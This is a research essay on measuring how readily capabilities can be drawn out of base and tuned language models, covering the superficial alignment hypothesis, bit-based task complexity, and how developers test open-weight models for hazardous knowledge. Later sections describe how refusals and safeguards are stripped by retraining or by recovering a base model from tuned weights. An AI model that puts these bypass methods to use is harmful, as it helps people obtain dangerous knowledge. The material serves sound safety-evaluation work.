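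Developers can create this variety themselves. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite rare but important documents before pretraining, and pretraining data now commonly includes large amounts of synthetic text. If a developer rewrites technical papers this way, a fact from a single source could appear in many forms and might become easier to get from both the base and tuned models. A developer who wants to remove hazardous text should therefore filter the documents before rewriting them, because rewriting could produce many versions of a hazardous document.

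## Measuring how much information it takes to reach a capability

The experiments so far measured the effort needed to draw out an ability in different units, such as examples in a prompt, samples per question or steps of further training. Without a common unit, researchers could agree on every result and still disagree about how much instruction tuning adds. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed measuring all these kinds of effort in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that gets a given score out of a model.

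### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The measurement was meant to test the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. According to the hypothesis, a model gets nearly all its knowledge and capabilities from pretraining. Alignment, which here means the training that turns the model into an assistant, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users." If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model.

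Zhou and colleagues trained a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, with no preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit writing forum, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the rest from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the model's replies to 300 requests with those of other models. They rated its reply at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. They also tended to prefer its replies to those of a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

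The model could hold a conversation even though none of the 1,000 examples was one, and adding 30 handwritten conversations made it much better at this. The result was striking in 2023, but the workers were judging which reply they preferred, which is a poor test of knowledge.

The hypothesis was also too vague to test properly, because Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities", or say what score a model must reach, and after how many examples, for the hypothesis to hold. Suppose a base model solves 30% of a set of problems when given bare questions, 70% after tuning on 1,000 examples and 80% after 100,000. A supporter could say the ability came from pretraining, since 1,000 examples brought out most of it, while a critic could say tuning was still adding ability at 100,000.

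### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as a set of possible inputs, how often each one occurs, and a rule for scoring the answers. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program P has to contain everything it needs. The complexity given a model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the same score when it can also use the model's weights, θ:

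C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

As an invented example, suppose the task is to name the capital of any of 195 countries with 100% accuracy. Without a model, the program must contain the whole list, which might take 15,000 bits. With a model that has memorized every capital, the program only has to prompt it with text such as "The capital of Peru is", which might take 500 bits. The model then contains 14,500 bits of information about the task.

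If the model doesn't know ten of the capitals, the program has to include them, which might bring it to 1,100 bits. But if the target is only 90%, the program can leave them out and would be 500 bits again. How much missing knowledge lengthens the program therefore depends on the target.

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, for many complex and useful tasks, a short program can reach a high score once it has access to a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide what counts as "short" or "high", so they plotted the best score they could reach at each program length instead of picking a threshold.

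### Turning prompts, examples and adapters into programs

No general method can find the shortest program for every task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore wrote many programs and kept those that no other program beat on both length and score. Each program was a Python script plus any data it needed, and its length did not include standard software libraries. The table shows the main kinds of programs.

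| Kind of program | What it contains | Length of the script alone |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | Code to run the model on each question | 2,952 bits |
| Prompt | The same, plus a compressed prompt with solved examples | 3,704 bits |
| Small dataset | Compressed training examples and code to train the model on them | 2,832 bits |
| Adapter | A small set of extra weights and code to add them to the model | 8,376 bits |

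The programs use the model to compress text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and a token with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. A prompt made of tokens to which the model gives high probability therefore adds very few bits. Adapter weights normally take 16 bits each, so an adapter with 1,000 weights adds 16,000 bits.

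Prompts generally gave the best results among the shortest programs, small datasets among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest. Three arguments for the hypothesis had seemed separate: that it is enough to write a good prompt, to provide a few examples, or to change a few weights. They turned out to correspond to different parts of one curve.

Only the finished program counts towards the length. An adapter may have been trained on 395,000 mathematics problems, but the program contains only the resulting weights.

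### A few hundred bytes for school mathematics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. For most experiments they used the version of each model from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The Olmo 3 models had not yet gone through midtraining, which includes instruction data and worked reasoning, so they were purer base models than Olmo 3 Base.

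On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or roughly a 90-word paragraph) raised the largest Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. The script with an empty prompt takes 2,952 bits, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more bits, or 176 bytes.

The model must have learned nearly all of the necessary mathematics in pretraining, because 176 bytes is too little information to teach arithmetic. The low starting scores probably reflect the bare prompts more than the models' mathematical ability, because base models often fail to answer a bare question.

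Further gains required much longer programs. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, which is the size of a single photograph and about 275 times the length of the first program. Even the longest programs did not do substantially better.

The results for translation were similar. A 3,992-bit program raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's BLEU score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. All three models needed slightly more than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows simple rules such as using no commas. Following arbitrary rules seems to take more information than solving sums, even though it requires less knowledge.

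The exact lengths of the shortest programs shouldn't be taken too literally. Changing the programming language alters every length by up to a fixed amount, which hardly matters for a program of several megabytes but could matter a lot for one of 545 bytes.

### The same models after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on the final post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and the smaller Olmo 3 model. Before post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K was 58.4%, and reaching it took a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes). After post-training, its best score was 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. Before post-training, the Olmo 3 model needed 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best IFEval score. After post-training, 10,000 bits were nearly enough to reach its best scores.

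They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it. This is a precise version of the surfacing view, and it explains why a tuned model can be much easier to use even if it contains no more knowledge.

The 6.2-gigabyte figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about 48 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes, so the program was almost certainly a complete retrained copy of SmolLM3. A program that long could work without the original model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the size of the whole mathematics dataset at about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the dataset and repeated the training would be more than a thousand times shorter, provided it could reproduce the training exactly. All the published lengths are upper bounds, since someone may always find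 a shorter program.

Another problem is that both models' post-training included training data for the two tests. SmolLM3's developers, for example, used synthetic questions based on GSM8K's training set and instructions modelled on IFEval's rules. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain the drop in program length. To separate out this effect, they also tested the models on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their discussion of the drop relies on the mathematics and rule-following tests.

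Some of the effects attributed to post-training in this comparison may also come from midtraining. If the earlier versions were those used in the other experiments, the finished SmolLM3 had gone through another 3.2 trillion tokens of pretraining as well as post-training.

A short program after post-training doesn't show where the ability came from. A developer could take a model that knew no capitals and train it on the full list, and a 500-bit program might then be enough to make it name them. The program length before tuning is more informative, because if a short program already reaches the target score with the base model, tuning had little to add at that score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no such program for SmolLM3 at 82.8%.

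### Objections to the hypothesis

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected that models keep improving long after they have learned the right format. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Scores followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is the score and D is the number of examples. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the score would take 16 times as many examples.

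They also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more examples.

Their most informative comparison was between two versions of Llama-3-8B, each tuned on 1,000 examples. The version tuned on Zhou and colleagues' general examples solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, and the version tuned on GSM8K's training problems solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged the answers using the instructions from the *LIMA* study, it preferred the general version's answers 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. Preference tests like the one in *LIMA* can therefore fail to measure whether a model's answers are correct.

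Raghavendra and colleagues also tested how well models use facts they had never seen. They collected 100 news events from after Llama-3-8B's training data ended, put the relevant event in the prompt, and asked questions that required one more step of reasoning. For example, the model was told which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 and had to name the artist's father. The base model got 34% right. It got 48% after tuning on Zhou and colleagues' general examples, and 71% after tuning on older multi-step questions. Learning to answer in the right format seems to account for some of the gain, but practice in combining facts helped more. Someone who gives a model technical documents to work from might benefit in the same way, but the test had only 100 questions.

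Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to specify a target score. Their version allows that a short program may be enough to score 72%, while 95% could take vastly more information. That answers the objection about continued improvement, but partly by weakening the claim, because almost any result can fit it as long as "short" and "high" have no fixed values.

Their definition also explains why general examples worked poorly. Task complexity depends on the best program of each length, and 1,000 varied chatbot replies are a bad program for mathematics. The result is still evidence against the original idea that one small, general set of examples would bring out everything a model can do.

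Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the Olmo models, makes a similar criticism. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite his *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) for the argument that performance keeps rising with more post-training, and they give the same reply. Lambert's Interconnects blog post *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* sets out the reasoning. A few thousand examples can transform a model's style and raise its scores on chat tests, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, however, can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and improve its scores on a wide range of tests. Lambert considers this change far from superficial.

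But Lambert agrees with much of the surfacing view. He describes post-training as extracting and amplifying useful behaviour that the base model already has, and compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps the same chassis and engine but gets much faster by improving everything around them. He says the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new. The disagreement is mostly about the word "superficial", since a change that takes few bits to describe can still transform what a model does.

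In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge differently, as knowledge a model can gain through changes to its output layer alone. This layer turns the network's final activations into a score for each possible token, so changing it can alter the choice of words but not the earlier processing. They trained only the output layers of two Llama 2 base models to imitate the chat versions.

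On average, the new output layer recovered 58% of the chat models' gain in mathematics and 78% of their gain in truthfulness, and it eliminated unsafe and toxic replies in the tests. On a problem about the total cost of some pastries, the base model added three prices together and got $203. With the new output layer, it correctly calculated the individual costs as $204, $160 and $330 but gave the total as $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues concluded that alignment also involves deeper changes, especially for reasoning.

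Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to limit "superficial" to the last layer. When they tried the last-layer method on Olmo 3, it produced neither short programs nor high scores. An output layer is large because it has separate weights for every token in the vocabulary. An adapter can instead make small changes throughout the network. Chen and colleagues' results show where in the network a change has to happen, while task complexity measures how much information the change contains.

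### Distinguishing elicitation from teaching

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) developed another measure in bits, aimed more directly at whether training draws out an ability or teaches it. They say the distinction matters for safety because people with few resources may be able to draw out an ability that a model already has, whereas teaching it a new one requires more information.

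Excess description length adds up how badly the model predicts each training answer just before it trains on it, then subtracts what the same number of new answers would cost the finished model:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L_test

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the answer to example i, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose a model has already learned the capitals but not the required answer format. Its losses on five examples might be 9, 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, with an L_test of 1 bit, which gives 14 − 5 = 9 bits. A model learning the grammar of an invented language might average 6 bits per example over 1,000 examples, with an L_test of 2 bits, which gives 6,000 − 2,000 = 4,000 bits.

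Donoway and colleagues also expect each added example to contribute less than the one before when the model already has the ability. When the model has to learn something new, they expect that the contribution per example may rise at first, because the model needs to see several parts of the skill before it can combine them. They report that teaching a model multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a later, related task by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* (2026), which applies the measure to language models, reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can often produce much of the model's best performance.

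One weakness of this measure is that a model can appear to learn quickly at first when it is just learning the format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the text that contains the answer. The result also depends on the training method, and so far the theory covers only training on worked examples, not reinforcement learning. The measure is not a direct test of knowledge, since a model can get better at predicting answers by picking up a shortcut.

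### Short programs can be hard to find

A six-digit code for a safe contains only about 20 bits of information, but someone who doesn't know it may have to try a million combinations. Short programs for language models can be similarly hard to find.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Each number controls the strength of a fixed, random change to the model's weights. They found the values using reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems. The model made about 90,000 attempts, four per problem in each of three passes, and each was marked against an answer key.

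The result depended heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the model reached only 83%. They suggest this is because worked solutions contain many irrelevant details, such as exact wording, that a tiny update can't store. In reinforcement learning, the only useful information is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

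The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect of training 26 bytes. In another set of tests in the same paper, training 13 numbers raised the model's GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from differences in prompting or grading. The model was also already instruction-tuned, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) is more relevant to base models. It reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gained through tuning.

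These experiments all relied on questions with known answers. A person looking for hazardous technical knowledge would usually have no answer key to guide the search. Program length therefore measures only part of the effort needed to elicit that knowledge, because it leaves out the computing power, expertise and reliable answers needed to find the program.

But only one person has to search for the program. Anyone can then copy its 545 bytes into a message, and the next user needs no answer key. Someone could also develop a general prompt like URIAL on harmless questions and then use it on dangerous ones. It is unclear whether such a prompt would draw out accurate specialist knowledge, and Raghavendra and colleagues' results with general examples suggest that it might work poorly on difficult tasks.

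### Applying the measure to hazardous knowledge

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help people judge whether it is safe to publish a model's weights. If I(T_δ; θ) is low for an unsafe task, the weights do not make the task much easier. They did not test this use, and no published study appears to have measured task complexity for a hazardous task.

Nobody knows how to estimate C(T_δ), the complexity without a model, for a task like answering technical questions in ordinary English. For the list of capitals, a programmer could write out the list and compress it. But a program that answers technical questions would first have to interpret English, and nobody knows how short such a program could be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues could not measure I(T_δ; θ) even for school mathematics. C(T_δ) may also be the wrong baseline for a decision about release, because people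 already have textbooks, search engines and other published models. A developer would want to know how much the new model shortens the program for someone who has all of these.

The complexity given the weights is easier to estimate, but the estimates are only upper bounds. Finding a 500-byte program that gets correct answers out of a base model would prove that the knowledge is easy to reach. A failed search would be only weak evidence that the knowledge is hard to reach, since a better prompt might exist, so the measure is better suited to showing that a model is dangerous than to showing that it is safe.

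Researchers would also need a reliable way to score answers. They could use WMDP, which a computer can mark, but they would then be measuring how many bits the model needs to recognize proxy knowledge, or just to guess better. Measuring whether the model can write usable instructions would require experts to grade its answers, probably for hundreds of programs.

Comparing two models with the same search method is more practical, because the missing baseline and loose bounds matter less. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments offer a starting point for such a comparison, since the text used to retrain a model can serve as a program. If each token took three bits after compression, the 305 million tokens of retraining that their filtered models withstood would make a program of about 115 megabytes, more than ten times as long as the program for the suppressed models. These lengths apply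 to recovering a whole field, but a program for answering a single question might need only the page containing the answer, because the filtered models could still use information in text they were given.

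## What developers test and release

Developers deciding whether to publish a model's weights test the model for dangerous capabilities, often with WMDP among other tests, rather than measuring task complexity. The results depend on which version of the model they test. By the end of training, a developer has several versions to choose from or can easily make them.

| Version tested | What the result describes | What it can miss |
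|---|---|---|
| Finished model behind the company's filters | What customers can get from the product | Anything the filters and refusals hold back |
| Finished model on its own | What people get if they download it and use it unchanged | Knowledge hidden by refusals |
| "Helpful-only" version, trained to help without refusing | What the model can do once it stops refusing | Gains from further training on the hazardous subject |
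| Version also trained on the hazardous subject | Roughly what a skilled and well-funded user could achieve | Facts that earlier tuning erased, and anything the developer's methods failed to draw out |
| Base model | What the model learned before post-training | Skill at using tools and finishing long tasks |

### Testing a product

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers has good reason to test the finished product, because that is all its customers can use. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) judged Amazon's model safe to release "under the current mitigation stack", which combines trained refusals, content filters and monitoring.

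An outside firm studied the model with nearly 800 participants. The firm concluded that the model was below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but meaningfully improved the technical planning of radiological attacks. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights.

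Developers of open models have often estimated harm by reporting how often the finished model refuses unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, calls this a "key flaw", because determined attackers can retrain a model once they have its weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before gpt-oss-120b's release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model extensively but not build one like it from scratch. They made a version that almost never refused, and further versions trained to do as well as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

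In biology, retraining raised many scores. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline on the long-form questions that the released model had refused to answer, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing. This suggests that the released model already had much of the knowledge needed for these tests, or could look it up.

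Retraining made little difference on the cybersecurity tests, because the released model had never refused them. Its score on professional hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the puzzles would take about 367 attempts at each. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up on promising approaches too soon. A base model would be unlikely to do better at this kind of work.

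OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability in biology is meaningful help that would let a novice create a known biological threat. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The retrained model scored one point higher than a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the threshold.

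This is much better evidence about the worst case than a refusal rate, but it does not set a firm upper limit. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of the model. They add that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning, and that further pretraining, for example on documents OpenAI had filtered out, might increase those capabilities more than their method did.

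They also started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b rather than its base model. This was sensible because OpenAI was not going to publish the base weights, but it means the study can't show whether the base model would have produced facts that the tuned model no longer produced.

### Leaving retraining out

Meta acknowledged that it assessed Code World Model, its open-weight coding model, without this kind of retraining. In its May 2026 report, it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. Meta instead tried to get the best from the model by testing a range of system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and reporting the highest score in each area.

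The company acknowledged that models sometimes described in general terms how to approach a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps. It thought safety training might be the cause, and said a more comprehensive evaluation would include retraining, which it plans to add in future reports.

Meta's assumption about the user is weak. As Wallace and colleagues note, people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, and a novice can download one.

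How much the omission matters depends on the test. Many biology tests use harmless proxy questions that models rarely refuse. In OpenAI's study, the released model often refused questions on only one of the company's four biology tests, the one with long-form questions about creating a threat. Refusals were also rare in Meta's chemical and biological tests, so removing refusals would probably have changed those scores little. Retraining the model on the subject could have changed them more, but we can't tell how much from Meta's results.

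### Comparing a model with those already available

OpenAI, Meta and Reflection AI all considered marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, publishing another adds little to what a malicious user can do.

The choice of comparison models can bias the result in either direction. Wallace and colleagues retrained their own model but not the other open models, so they probably overstated how far ahead gpt-oss-120b was. Even so, another open model matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss-120b on most biology tests. Meta compared Code World Model with three open models from 2025 and found that it generally did no better. Newer models would probably have been stronger, so using older ones made the test stricter.

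Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam relies most explicitly on marginal risk. The company rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. This rating means the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. For most of the biology tests, Reflection AI compared Beam with 12 other open models.

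Beam can therefore be rated "Limited" and still know a lot. It came first on the test of work with human pathogens, but four other models scored within about a percentage point of it, so by the marginal standard it adds little to what was already available. All 13 models, including Beam, scored high in absolute terms, well above the human experts' reference score.

Judging only marginal risk also allows danger to build up. Suppose each new model scores three points higher than the best one available, and each developer decides that three points is too small to matter. After ten releases, the best available model would score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

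### What Reflection AI tested

Reflection AI's safety chapter describes hazard tests of tuned versions of Beam. It reports none for the pretrained checkpoint (the model before post-training) or for a version retrained to stop refusing. The technical report's chapter on general performance has a section on base-model evaluations, but the risk ratings do not refer to it.

One of the company's safety test suites has a "base model only mode", which probably means the finished model with nothing added. The report doesn't define the phrase, but it lists this mode next to others that add a search tool or hostile instructions.

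The lack of a helpful-only version makes the company's trial with novices harder to interpret. Participants using Beam averaged 0.4 out of 100, and those using Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, though one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. The Beam group's lower score may therefore reflect the model's refusals more than a lack of knowledge, and someone with the weights could remove the refusals.

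Reflection AI made Beam by combining a model trained mainly for capability with another trained for safety and alignment. It could have tested the capability model, which had less safety training, but the safety chapter gives no hazard results for that model alone. Such results would matter because Beam's pretraining filters did not yet target each kind of harm separately, so Beam relies heavily on refusals to keep hazardous knowledge from users.

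Beam's weights appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on October 16, 2026, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Reflection AI reports releasing Beam in three numerical formats, along with a small companion model that speeds up text generation. It does not list the pretrained checkpoint among the releases. When the company recommends Beam "as a base model for fine-tuning", it means a starting point for further training, not the pretrained checkpoint.

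### Withholding the base model

Some developers withhold the base version of a model and release only the tuned one. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, by Plečko and colleagues, compares base and tuned versions of several models but includes no base version of Microsoft's Phi-4. They write that Microsoft did not release it "due to safety concerns," citing the company's technical report. They don't specify whether the concern was hazardous knowledge, offensive text or something else, so their second-hand account can't show that Microsoft had found the base model to be more dangerous than the tuned one.

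Outside researchers can't measure what tuning added to Phi-4 or removed from it, because Microsoft withheld the base version. Khalil and Mourad could show that tuning made the surface areas of lakes harder to get from Gemma 3 only because Google had published both the base and tuned versions.

In August 2025, less than two weeks after OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had made the model behave much like a base model again. According to the article, the result had some error and did not recover the original weights.

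If outsiders can do this reliably, withholding the base weights mainly delays access. It stops people who lack the skill to change the model only until someone with that skill publishes the result. Withholding would protect facts for longer only if post-training had erased them from the tuned weights. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened in gpt-oss-20b because they don't have the original base model for comparison.

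### Whether base models need their own tests

One view is that a thorough test of the tuned model covers the risk from the base model. Wallace and colleagues come closest to applying it. A tuned model can usually follow instructions, use tools and work through long tasks better than its base version, so once it stops refusing, it should also be more useful to a novice. The multiple-choice evidence fits this view, since tuning barely changed the WMDP scores of the two small models that O'Brien and colleagues compared.

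The other view is that developers should test a base model before publishing it, because users may be able to get information from it that the tuned model rarely gives. This argument rests mainly on experiments with harmless facts, such as the lake areas used by Khalil and Mourad. Microsoft AI (2026) also describes pretraining and midtraining as the source of its base model's "broad predictive competence and knowledge". If most knowledge comes from those stages, the base model is an obvious place to test for it.

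The disagreement can be stated more exactly. Let U(w) be the highest score that a particular user could reach on a hazardous task starting from weights w. If a developer publishes both versions, the user can choose the better starting point and reach

max { U(base), U(tuned) }

A developer who tests only the tuned version gets a score s that is at most U(tuned), apart from measurement error. The developer can treat that score as a limit on the risk only if the test drew out about as much dangerous knowledge as a user could, and the base model is not a better starting point for the user.

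Whether the base model is a better starting point depends on the user and the task. For an obscure fact, someone who can write a good few-shot prompt but can't retrain a model may do better with the base version. For a 50-step plan, the same person would probably do better with a tuned version that no longer refuses. Someone with a large budget could retrain either version, which should narrow the difference unless tuning had erased something important.

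OpenAI's study largely met the first condition. The second mattered less for OpenAI's decision because the company published only the tuned weights. Meta and Reflection AI did not report tests of a version trained to stop refusing, so their scores put a much weaker limit on what even the tuned models they assessed could do. A developer who tested that way and published the base weights would know little about what the base model could add.

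Some tests of a base model would be very easy to run, because the developer already has the weights and letter scoring on WMDP needs only one prediction per question. If the base model scored clearly higher than the tuned one, the developer would know to look further. If the scores were similar, the two models might still differ in how readily they produce facts without a list of options, so the developer would also need open-ended questions with few-shot prompts and repeated samples. Experts would have to grade any long answers, which would be the main expense. An unmodified base model would be poorly suited to tests that require hours of tool use.

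*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers, according to how safe they have proved to be and the risks in context. A developer could apply the same idea to different versions of one model by publishing the tuned weights and giving the base weights only to selected outside researchers. Those researchers could then compare the two versions before both were public. This would work only if the tuned weights were safe to publish even with their refusals removed.
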